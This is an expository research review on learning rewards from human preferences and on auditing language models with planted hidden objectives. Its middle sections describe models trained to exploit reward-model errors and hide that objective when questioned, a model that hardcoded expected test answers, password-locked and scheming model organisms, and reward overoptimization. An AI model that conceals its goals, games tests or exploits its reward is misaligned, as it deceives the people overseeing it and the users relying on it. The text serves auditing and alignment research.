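A better account of people's choices is useful only if it leads to a better reward. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set under each account, and worked out the best driving policy for that reward. They scored each policy by its true earnings, with random driving at 0 and the best possible driving at 1, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

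With about 180 or more comparisons, both accounts produced near-optimal driving every time. With about 18 to 90, the regret account did so more often than the other, although its advantage at the smallest size wasn't statistically significant.

The total-reward account did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. With the comparisons from the first round of data collection, it scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret account scored 0.999. Both clips in each of those pairs had the same number of moves before any delivery ended, so under the total-reward account the comparisons couldn't determine whether an extra move cost or earned money (the constant-shift problem). The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ended early. When they later removed only these pairs from the full dataset, the total-reward score fell back to −12.7.

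They could see this failure because they knew the true dollar values. A developer collecting feedback from real users might not know that the data lacked a necessary kind of comparison.

Part of the regret account's advantage may have nothing to do with human psychology. In simulations on 100 random grids, a program answered according to one account and the learner assumed the same account, so both learners were right about how their teacher chose. With 30 comparisons, the regret learner produced near-optimal driving on 83 grids and the total-reward learner on 73. Choices based on regret therefore seem to be more informative in this game, whether a person or a program makes them.

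The researchers also took the rewards learned from people and tested them on 100 new grids with the same dollar values. The regret account did better with some amounts of data and about equally well with others, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### When the wrong account still works

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the total-reward account works at all if people choose by regret. A learner that treats regret-based choices as judgments of total reward learns each move's *advantage* instead of its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best available move and negative for any other, by the amount of reward the move loses in the long run. In the five-move example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

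An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves perfectly, because exact advantages are the true reward plus a harmless kind of shaping, in which each state's potential is the best total the agent can earn from there. Learned advantages contain errors, however. If the learned values of the moves in a loop add up to slightly more than 0, the agent can gain by repeating the loop forever.

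The reward that Marklund and colleagues' learner inferred also included long-term value, and the learner ended up with the worst possible behaviour. Their teacher gave a clip credit for the value of where it ended but, unlike the regret account, didn't subtract the value of where it began. People in the delivery game subtracted only about half of that starting value, so a learner that assumes their choices are based on total reward might still make some of the same error.

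The 2023 study also applies this reading to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often collect comparisons from conversations with several turns, then train the model as if each conversation ended with its next reply. This makes more sense if the reward model has learned an advantage rather than a reward, because an advantage already includes the reply's effects on what happens later.

### Changing how people answer

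Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the learner to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. In each experiment, they steered one group towards total reward and another towards regret, and left a third alone as a control.

**Showing the quantity.** While comparing clips, people saw either the money earned in each clip or its regret, called "opportunity cost". Showing either number requires knowing the true reward, so it wouldn't be possible with real users.

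People learned to calculate a quantity and practised using it to make choices, with feedback. The researchers then asked them which path had the higher value of that quantity, so this experiment combined training with a change of question. In a second version, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards.

**Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The total-reward group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

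The table shows how often people chose the clip that an error-free version of each account would choose.

| Change | People per group | Match with total reward: control | Match with total reward: steered | Match with regret: control | Match with regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
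| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the shifts towards total reward were statistically significant. The shifts towards regret were significant when people saw the quantity or trained on the same game, but not when they moved to a new game or answered a reworded question. The control groups' choices already matched regret more often than total reward, which left less room for improvement on regret.

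The new game may also have been tiring. On a seven-point scale, people who had trained on regret rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who had trained on total reward. They also rated their own ability to judge the quantity lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. A difficulty of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that the steered groups' answers produced better rewards when the learner assumed the matching account, in every case but one. When people had trained on total reward, their answers followed that account much more closely than the control group's, yet the learned reward was often poor. The researchers had chosen the clips mostly at random, so the data contained too few pairs in which one clip ended early. Adding 50 such pairs, labeled by a program, improved the results.

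The evidence for better rewards is weaker than the evidence for changed choices. The researchers judged the rewards by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test, and most groups had only nine or ten people. Two of the improvements came from regret groups whose choices hadn't measurably shifted, so those improvements may have had another cause.

Question wording can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The question about better decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the drop wasn't significant. The researchers wrote another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider how things had turned out. It instead shifted choices significantly towards regret, by a measure based on predicted probabilities.

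### Whether people adopted the goal

This design separates what people want from how they express it. Everyone in the rewording experiment learned the same dollar values, but people made different choices when the question was worded differently. The researchers also considered whether the training had only taught people the dollar values better. If so, one group's choices should have fit both accounts best, but each group's choices best fit the account it had learned.

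This reasoning assumes that people both understood the goal and adopted it. Knox and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5, so nobody earned more by caring about the van's imaginary profits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also paid fixed amounts, so by Smith's standards the people in both studies were playing a role.

To pay people for correct answers, the experimenter would have to decide whether the correct clip is the one with more reward or the one with less regret, and the payments would then teach people that rule. Paying people according to how much the trained van earns would instead give them little reason to think hard about any single answer, because one answer among hundreds has little effect on the van.

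Both studies used a quiz to remove people who hadn't understood the game. They also removed anyone who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. In Knox and colleagues' study, the quiz removed 58 of 143 people and the sheep rule another 35. The sheep rule excludes people whose choices clearly contradict the target. Developers can't apply such a rule to real users, because they don't know those users' goals.

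Exclusions can also make the groups less comparable. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the total-reward group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, and recruited replacements. The people who remained in the first two groups had therefore been selected more heavily.

People can also follow a rule without accepting it. After the training experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed that the path their rule favored was better. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the regret group averaged 6.3 and the total-reward group 4.2. But both groups had followed their rules in roughly 75% of their choices.

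## Objectives trained into models for auditors to find

In a model organism, the target is inside the language model, and auditors have to find it. This tests the auditors' method, which may be questioning the model, searching its training data or inspecting its internal workings.

The same behaviour can serve several objectives, as it did in CoinRun, so checking that a model behaves as intended isn't enough to show that it learned the intended objective.

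### An auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models scored highly, even when users wouldn't want that. Højmark and colleagues later measured a similar tendency that nobody had planted.

The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on synthetic articles, memos and paper abstracts about 52 invented errors in reward models. These errors included favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving out the other five. They also trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

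After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out errors more often, which would not be expected of a model that had learned only 47 separate habits. In another check, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model error, and then answered a question about a different article. It often exploited the new error, and did so more than when the article instead described a bias of mathematicians or academic reviewers. Models trained without the synthetic documents exploited the new error much less.

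Four teams then audited the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three received its weights (the numbers that define it) and a large sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million pretraining texts, about 450 of which (0.01%) were synthetic documents about the errors. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies. To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the errors and explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself.

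Two teams could also use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts.

| Team | Access | Hours to the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Not found after 14 or more | 70 or more |

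The key discovery was the synthetic documents, because a team that found them could get the full list of errors by searching the data or asking the model.

Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of them was also active on the synthetic documents. (The 90 minutes exclude the time spent training the SAEs.) Team 2 reached a similar feature after cataloguing the model's odd habits. Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's replies, which led the model to mention reward models and an invented Oxford study about them. The team planned to search the data for these terms, but first found the documents through an unusual name that recurred in the data. Team 4 never found the cause and identified less than 15% of the behaviours.

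According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Team 1's speed surprised the researchers, who later found a simpler explanation. When they searched the training data by meaning, using Team 1's sentence as the query, they found the synthetic documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so the team may not have extracted a secret from the model.

In another case, SAEs did better than searching the data for similar text. If the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, the search finds only more recipes, but SAE features for reward-model errors are active alongside those for cooking while the model writes it.

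The game shows that auditors can find a planted objective when the training data explains it. A real model's training data may contain no such explanation. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

Some of the techniques gave different results in a replication. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Marks and colleagues' model had mentioned reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a description of the assistant. Both techniques almost always failed on the new model. An SAE still contained a feature that was active both when the model exploited errors and when it read the synthetic documents. The researchers didn't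 run another auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

### Replacing the human auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and the agents also uncovered a planted goal.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) proposed a standard way to measure progress, in which researchers give an agent a new tool and see whether it finds more planted objectives. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that great science comes from new theories, which can't be compared with old ones by a number. Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

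*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or example conversations that showed it. They then used two kinds of further training, one more effective than the other, to make the models less likely to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

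The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most settings it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the investigator could tell which guess was right. Each figure below comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

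| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting replies with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

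The three best tools didn't examine the model's internals. Tools that did helped somewhat on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, those tools made results worse on average.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

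The best tool's 58.0% is an average over four equal-sized groups of models. It scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups that had learned from documents, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two. If the researchers had planted every behaviour with documents, the tool would have scored about 85%.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues named this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three reasons for it.

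The investigator never tried continuing raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. When it chose the first words of a reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model probably made such a difference because it automatically generated many varied prompts.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Petri's default tests mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and investigators that read its summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own as investigators that didn't. Half of those that read the summaries pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that the others almost never raised. The tool for encouraging honesty often made models claim faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

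The third problem was interpreting the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that simply returned the expected test answers. An SAE produced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

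In other cases, a tool did lead to the answer. Some models criticized AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one group of models, the investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE's features about AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about policy. Two of the tools with a helper model raised the count to 15.

A low AuditBench score can therefore mean that the investigator used a tool badly, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same tool. For the same reason, a tool that produces relevant evidence in a separate test may not help in an audit.

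### Traces left by planting

Planting an objective can make it unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow set of data. They gave each model and its original version the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web passages and averaged the difference between the two models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

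The passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, but the average difference often revealed it. Training on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. The researchers translated the difference into words and got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added it back into the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cats.

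An AI agent with this information and up to five questions identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. Without the information, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. For more detailed descriptions of the objective, the rates were 30% with the information and 1% without it.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. To test this, they removed the difference from three models' activations. All three got worse at predicting the data used to plant the behaviour, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. They also found that the kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An auditor who relies on these traces may therefore do well on models with planted behaviours but badly on commercial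 models.

One suggested remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding just one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably, but in one Llama model it also weakened the planted beliefs.

Mixing might hide a behaviour or just plant less of it. To tell these apart, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared models that showed the behaviour about equally often. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They then looked for the quirks with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons,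 made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Other choices made a larger and more consistent difference. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for one of the model's original training stages, instead of training a finished model further. The researchers also tried distillation, in which a model without the quirk learns it from the replies of a model that has it.

| How the model learned the quirk | Average share of tests in which an oracle revealed it |
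|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, as part of an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a directly trained model, all methods | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model given extra DPO training | 6.0% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant a quirk is often written in an unnatural style, which the trained model picks up. A distilled model, by contrast, is trained only on another model's ordinary replies.

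The ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk, the auditing tool and the original model. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps, though the researchers checked this for only one quirk. All the models had about a billion parameters, and larger models with more dangerous objectives may behave differently.

The best results generally came from tools that compared the model containing the planted quirk with a version without it. Auditors of a commercial model may not have such a version.

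### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a target can also harm unrelated abilities. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an early research note, tested several public collections of planted models. Most had become less consistent in their preferences, and many followed instructions less well, even when they did well on a standard knowledge test.

Some models also repeated their training data without being asked. The AuditBench documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 texts from smaller AuditBench models trained on such documents, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the planted behaviour as fact. By these figures, about 3% of all the texts revealed the planted behaviour unprompted.

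One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained these smaller models in a format without written reasoning, which probably explained some of the faults. The developer added that the main results came from the larger Llama models. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, since a model trained to be poetic, for instance, will naturally follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that such conspicuous quirks are a problem for testing auditors.

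Auditors can exploit the leaks. Independent researchers reported in the comments that they had an AuditBench investigator read texts to which a planted model assigned a much higher probability than a trusted reference model did. The investigator's average detection rate was 73%, compared with 58.0% for AuditBench's own best tool. A model that had learned to deceive in some other way might not leak anything, so this tool could work very well on the benchmark yet be useless in practice.

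Damaging a model's general abilities doesn't always make auditing easier. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 small models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and planted the same rules again using DPO. The new versions chatted better and reasoned more like the original model. Wang, Bau and Wallace also tested the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's activations into the words they point to. The more a model's knowledge and chat quality improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. In 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

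These are correlations, and the training method may affect both the damage and the ease of auditing. But they suggest that a tool can fail because the test model is damaged, just as traces can make a tool succeed too easily. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a planted model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning as well as its target behaviour.

They also propose a way to undo some of the damage, by averaging the planted model's weights with the original's:

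new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

Setting q to 1 keeps the planted model, and setting it to 0 restores the original. A value in between loses some of the planted behaviour but makes the model more normal.

### Hard tests and realistic tests

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use model organisms for different purposes. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) distinguishes them as follows.

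| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method | A model that hides an ability until it receives a password |
| Natural | Show how a fault could arise in ordinary training | A model that becomes broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice |
| Constructed | Produce the feared kind of AI on purpose, to study how it behaves | A model trained to scheme |

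A worst-case model may not need realistic training. If its objective is harder to find than a real model's, a method that finds it should also work on real models. Ward classes AuditBench's models as worst-case. They resist questioning, but they also carry traces and leak training data, which a real model might not. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues themselves warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arise from more varied training. AuditBench may therefore be hard for an auditor who asks questions but easy for one who looks for traces.

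One commenter on Ward's post argued that model organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward replied that researchers need a good reason to believe the test is harder than the real problem.

Another response, recommended by Szablewski and colleagues, is to test every tool on models made in several ways, including by distillation, and to match how often the models show the behaviour. AuditBench varies the training but doesn't match this rate, so some models may be easier to audit because they show the behaviour more often.

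Sam Marks, who argued for measuring progress on models with planted objectives, also worried about techniques that work only on those models. Marks suggested also testing on models whose faults were discovered after release, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. The known fault would be an incomplete answer key, since the model may have other faults nobody has noticed.

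The resources needed to build test models limit their variety. By one estimate, the model for the original auditing game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, about 30% of it spent on getting the synthetic-document training to work. By the same estimate, a similar model would take 1.5 to 3 months now that the methods exist. Distillation produces a hard test with fewer resources than repeating a model's original training, which also requires access to the original data.

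### Removing a planted objective

Developers who find a bad objective and try to train it out might remove it, or they might only suppress the behaviour it causes, which could then return after the next round of training.

A 2026 experiment compared five training methods on this problem. The researchers planted three objectives in models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Each objective made the model follow a cue in a multiple-choice question, such as an authority's opinion, instead of working out the answer. Afterward, the models gave the cued answer 98.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the habit using similar questions with the same cues and correct answers.

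| Training method | How often models still followed the cue |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating correct answers) | 5% to 38% |
| Two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO | 2% to 100% |
| A form of self-distillation | 30% to 100% |
| DPO | 96% to 100% in eight of nine cases, 31% in the other |

Reinforcement learning often failed because the habit was too strong. The model tries several answers to a question and learns from differences in their rewards. If it follows the cue every time, all its answers get the same reward and it learns nothing.

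The researchers checked whether the planted objective had been removed or only suppressed by comparing the retrained models with models that had never had one. The clean models chose the cued answer 33% to 44% of the time, and the models retrained by supervised fine-tuning chose it 26% to 34% of the time. The difference was not significant. The researchers then trained the models further on new questions. More supervised fine-tuning weakened the habit further, while DPO on correct answers raised it only slightly on average, from 47% to 52% on the questions used for that test. The objective therefore seems to have been mostly removed, at least judging by the models' answers.

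But the researchers planted these objectives, so they could write training questions with exactly the right cues. A developer who doesn't know what a model has learned would have to find the objective first, or rely on general safety training, which this experiment didn't test.

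## Whether results carry over to real human feedback

Most tests so far simulate human feedback with a program or a language model. The most direct way to check whether their results hold for people is to run the same methods with both simulated and human feedback. Researchers rarely do this, because they use simulation largely to avoid the cost of human feedback.

The evidence that simulated results carry over to real human feedback is strongest for the shape of overoptimization, in which a score rises and then falls as optimization continues. The evidence is thinner for rankings of methods, such as whether reinforcement learning still beats best-of-n sampling with people if it does so in simulation. Absolute numbers, such as how many points a method gains, mostly don't carry over.

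### A simulated crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford (2023) compared simulated and human feedback for training chatbots. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write pairs of replies to 10,000 instructions, then collected one set of preferences between the replies from crowdworkers and another from OpenAI's language models. Simulated judges evaluated the models trained on simulated preferences, and human judges evaluated those trained on human preferences. Each model's score was its win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which the judge preferred its reply to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

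The simplest simulated annotator, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it was much more consistent. A single human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for a single GPT-4 judgement.

To imitate human inconsistency, the researchers built a pool of 13 annotators from three models and a variety of prompts, including one that favored long replies and another that favored short ones. The pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. For training, they also reversed a random 25% of the pool's labels. This raised disagreement within the pool from 26% to 43%, and the human figure lay between the two. The labels cost $6 per 1,000, compared with $300 for human ones.

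### Rankings of methods

The table shows win rates for the starting model and the four preference-based methods that the researchers tested both ways. Expert iteration trains the model to imitate replies that best-of-n sampling picks.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated gain over start | Human gain over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 10.1 points | 10.8 points |
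| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% | – | – |
| Imitating the preferred replies | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 points | −6.4 points |

The four methods came in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98, but this includes systems they didn't train, such as GPT-4, for which only the judges differed between the two halves. Among the six models they trained, the correlation was 0.94.

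Dubois and colleagues also used simulation to choose which methods to include in the human test. They left out two methods that had done badly during development, so the test can't show whether people would have ranked them higher. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, but the researchers have no human result for it.

Ranking the methods correctly also depended on noise in the labels. With GPT-4 as the only annotator, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but people preferred PPO. A researcher who chose GPT-4 alone because its labels were the cleanest would have picked the wrong method.

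When two systems are close, even human rankings are fragile. *Chatbot Arena* is a website where people vote between replies from anonymous chatbots. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two human votes from one Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models. Rankings based on model judges were not clearly more or less fragile. A simulation can therefore help separate good methods from bad ones even if it can't reliably show which of two good methods is better.

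### Overoptimization with human raters

Two years before Gao and colleagues published their laws, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured overoptimization with people as the judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized a range of policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with those written by the original posters.

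With light optimization, labellers liked the summaries better than before. As optimization increased, their approval fell further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with two kinds of proxy. One was a reward model trained on human comparisons. The other was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. People's approval peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less accurate as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback, but about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with it. The reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between these summaries.

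These results support the general pattern that Gao and colleagues found with a gold model, but they don't test the exact formulas.

Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in win rate with their crowdworkers and with their noisy simulated annotators. When GPT-4 alone provided the labels, the win rate kept rising. Their explanation is that a reward model can easily learn a consistent annotator's preferences, which leaves few errors for the policy to exploit. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, and the policy then exploits its errors.

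The researchers tested each source of noise separately. The pool of 13 annotators did not produce overoptimization in best-of-n sampling unless the researchers also randomly reversed some labels. GPT-4 alone produced it once they reversed some of its labels. Random reversals therefore mattered more than the variety of annotators.

The simulator's match with human data is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the simulator to reproduce overoptimization. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the smallest share that produced the effect. The simulated curves are therefore not a successful prediction of overoptimization, though the human curves are independent evidence that it is real.

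Label noise isn't the only cause, since Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell without it. They used proxies smaller than the gold model and searched through far more replies than the 1,024 in AlpacaFarm. GPT-4's consistent labels might also have led to a peak if AlpacaFarm's search had gone further.

### Errors that a gold model can't reveal

Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident-sounding answers, both scores rise as the policy's answers sound more confident, even though a person might judge those answers to be worse. A gold-model test can then make overoptimization look milder than it would be with people. Liu and colleagues report an extreme case, in which the policy learned to mislead both its judge and the gold model.

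The other common warning is that model-based evaluations are more consistent than human preferences. Dai and colleagues, whose method keeps a policy close to the reward model's training data, note this and say their method needs further tests in real settings. Their attempt at a more realistic test used a language model to imitate people.

After the gold-model experiments with InfoRM, their reward model that discards irrelevant features, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on real human preferences for dialogue and summarization. But they had GPT-4 judge the resulting policies, so these experiments test whether the method can learn from human labels, not whether people prefer what it produces.

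### Why the numbers don't carry over

In AlpacaFarm, only PPO improved on the starting model about as much with human feedback as it did in simulation. Expert iteration gained about a quarter as much with human feedback as in simulation. Imitating the preferred replies did no harm in simulation but made the model worse with human feedback. A developer who used the simulation to decide whether expert iteration was worth using could easily have decided wrongly.

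The researchers also settled on different KL penalties for PPO, 0.002 with simulated feedback and 0.02 with human feedback. They attribute such differences partly to the scale of the reward model's scores, which varies with the labels. The advice to stop before the peak carries over, but the setting that achieves this therefore has to come from human data.

The trained models themselves carried over worst. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge the best PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels.

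| Source of PPO's training labels | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| GPT-4 alone | 50% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| No preference training (starting model) | 44% |

The noisy annotators best predicted how methods would rank, but training on their labels produced a model that people liked no better than the one it started from. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels produced a better model but did not reveal overoptimization. A simulator for comparing methods therefore needs different properties from a source of labels for a real product.

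*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) provides another example of levels that differ. It compares human and model labels for how relevant a document is to a search. The models put far fewer documents in the lowest category, which suggests a looser standard for relevance. The study focuses mainly on the order of the documents, which a looser standard need not change. But anyone who used the models' labels to estimate the share of relevant results would get too high a figure.

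### Newer comparisons of people and models

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they are still more consistent than people. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, people who judged the same 300 pairs of replies agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and models was around 80% or higher, reaching at most 90.33%. By this measure, a model can match a person's choices as well as another person can and still be too predictable to represent a group of people.

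*RLTHF* (2025) compares models trained on different labels. People label a carefully chosen 6% or 7% of the comparisons, and AI labels are used for the rest. Models trained with DPO on this mixture did better than models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on human labels. However, the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If its preferences are similar to those of GPT-4o, which supplied the AI labels, it may have favoured the models trained on the mixture more than people would have.

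Average agreement can also hide systematic differences between the preferences of people and simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues checked preferences for longer replies and for replies containing lists, and found a fairly close match, though only on short answers to simple instructions. People preferred the longer reply 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For replies containing lists, the figures were 69% for people and 63% for simulated annotators.

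People and models disagree more when judging longer work. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) set up a website where people submit their own data and questions and choose between two complete analyses by AI agents. They collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, then had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the model judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3% more often. The model judges tended to favor analyses that had used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

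The people weren't obviously right, since a model judge may notice a statistical error that a user misses in a well-illustrated report. But someone using model judges to predict which agent users will choose would make systematic errors, and collecting more simulated votes wouldn't correct them. Random label noise, like the reversals in AlpacaFarm, doesn't reproduce this kind of systematic difference between people and model judges.

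### Choosing methods by their scores

Researchers also use measurable tasks to choose between methods, which can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The top method will score about 5 points above the average by luck alone, and that lead will vanish on a new test.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks"). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and tried again.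 The agents could also read one another's results. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For each benchmark, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of its headroom. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

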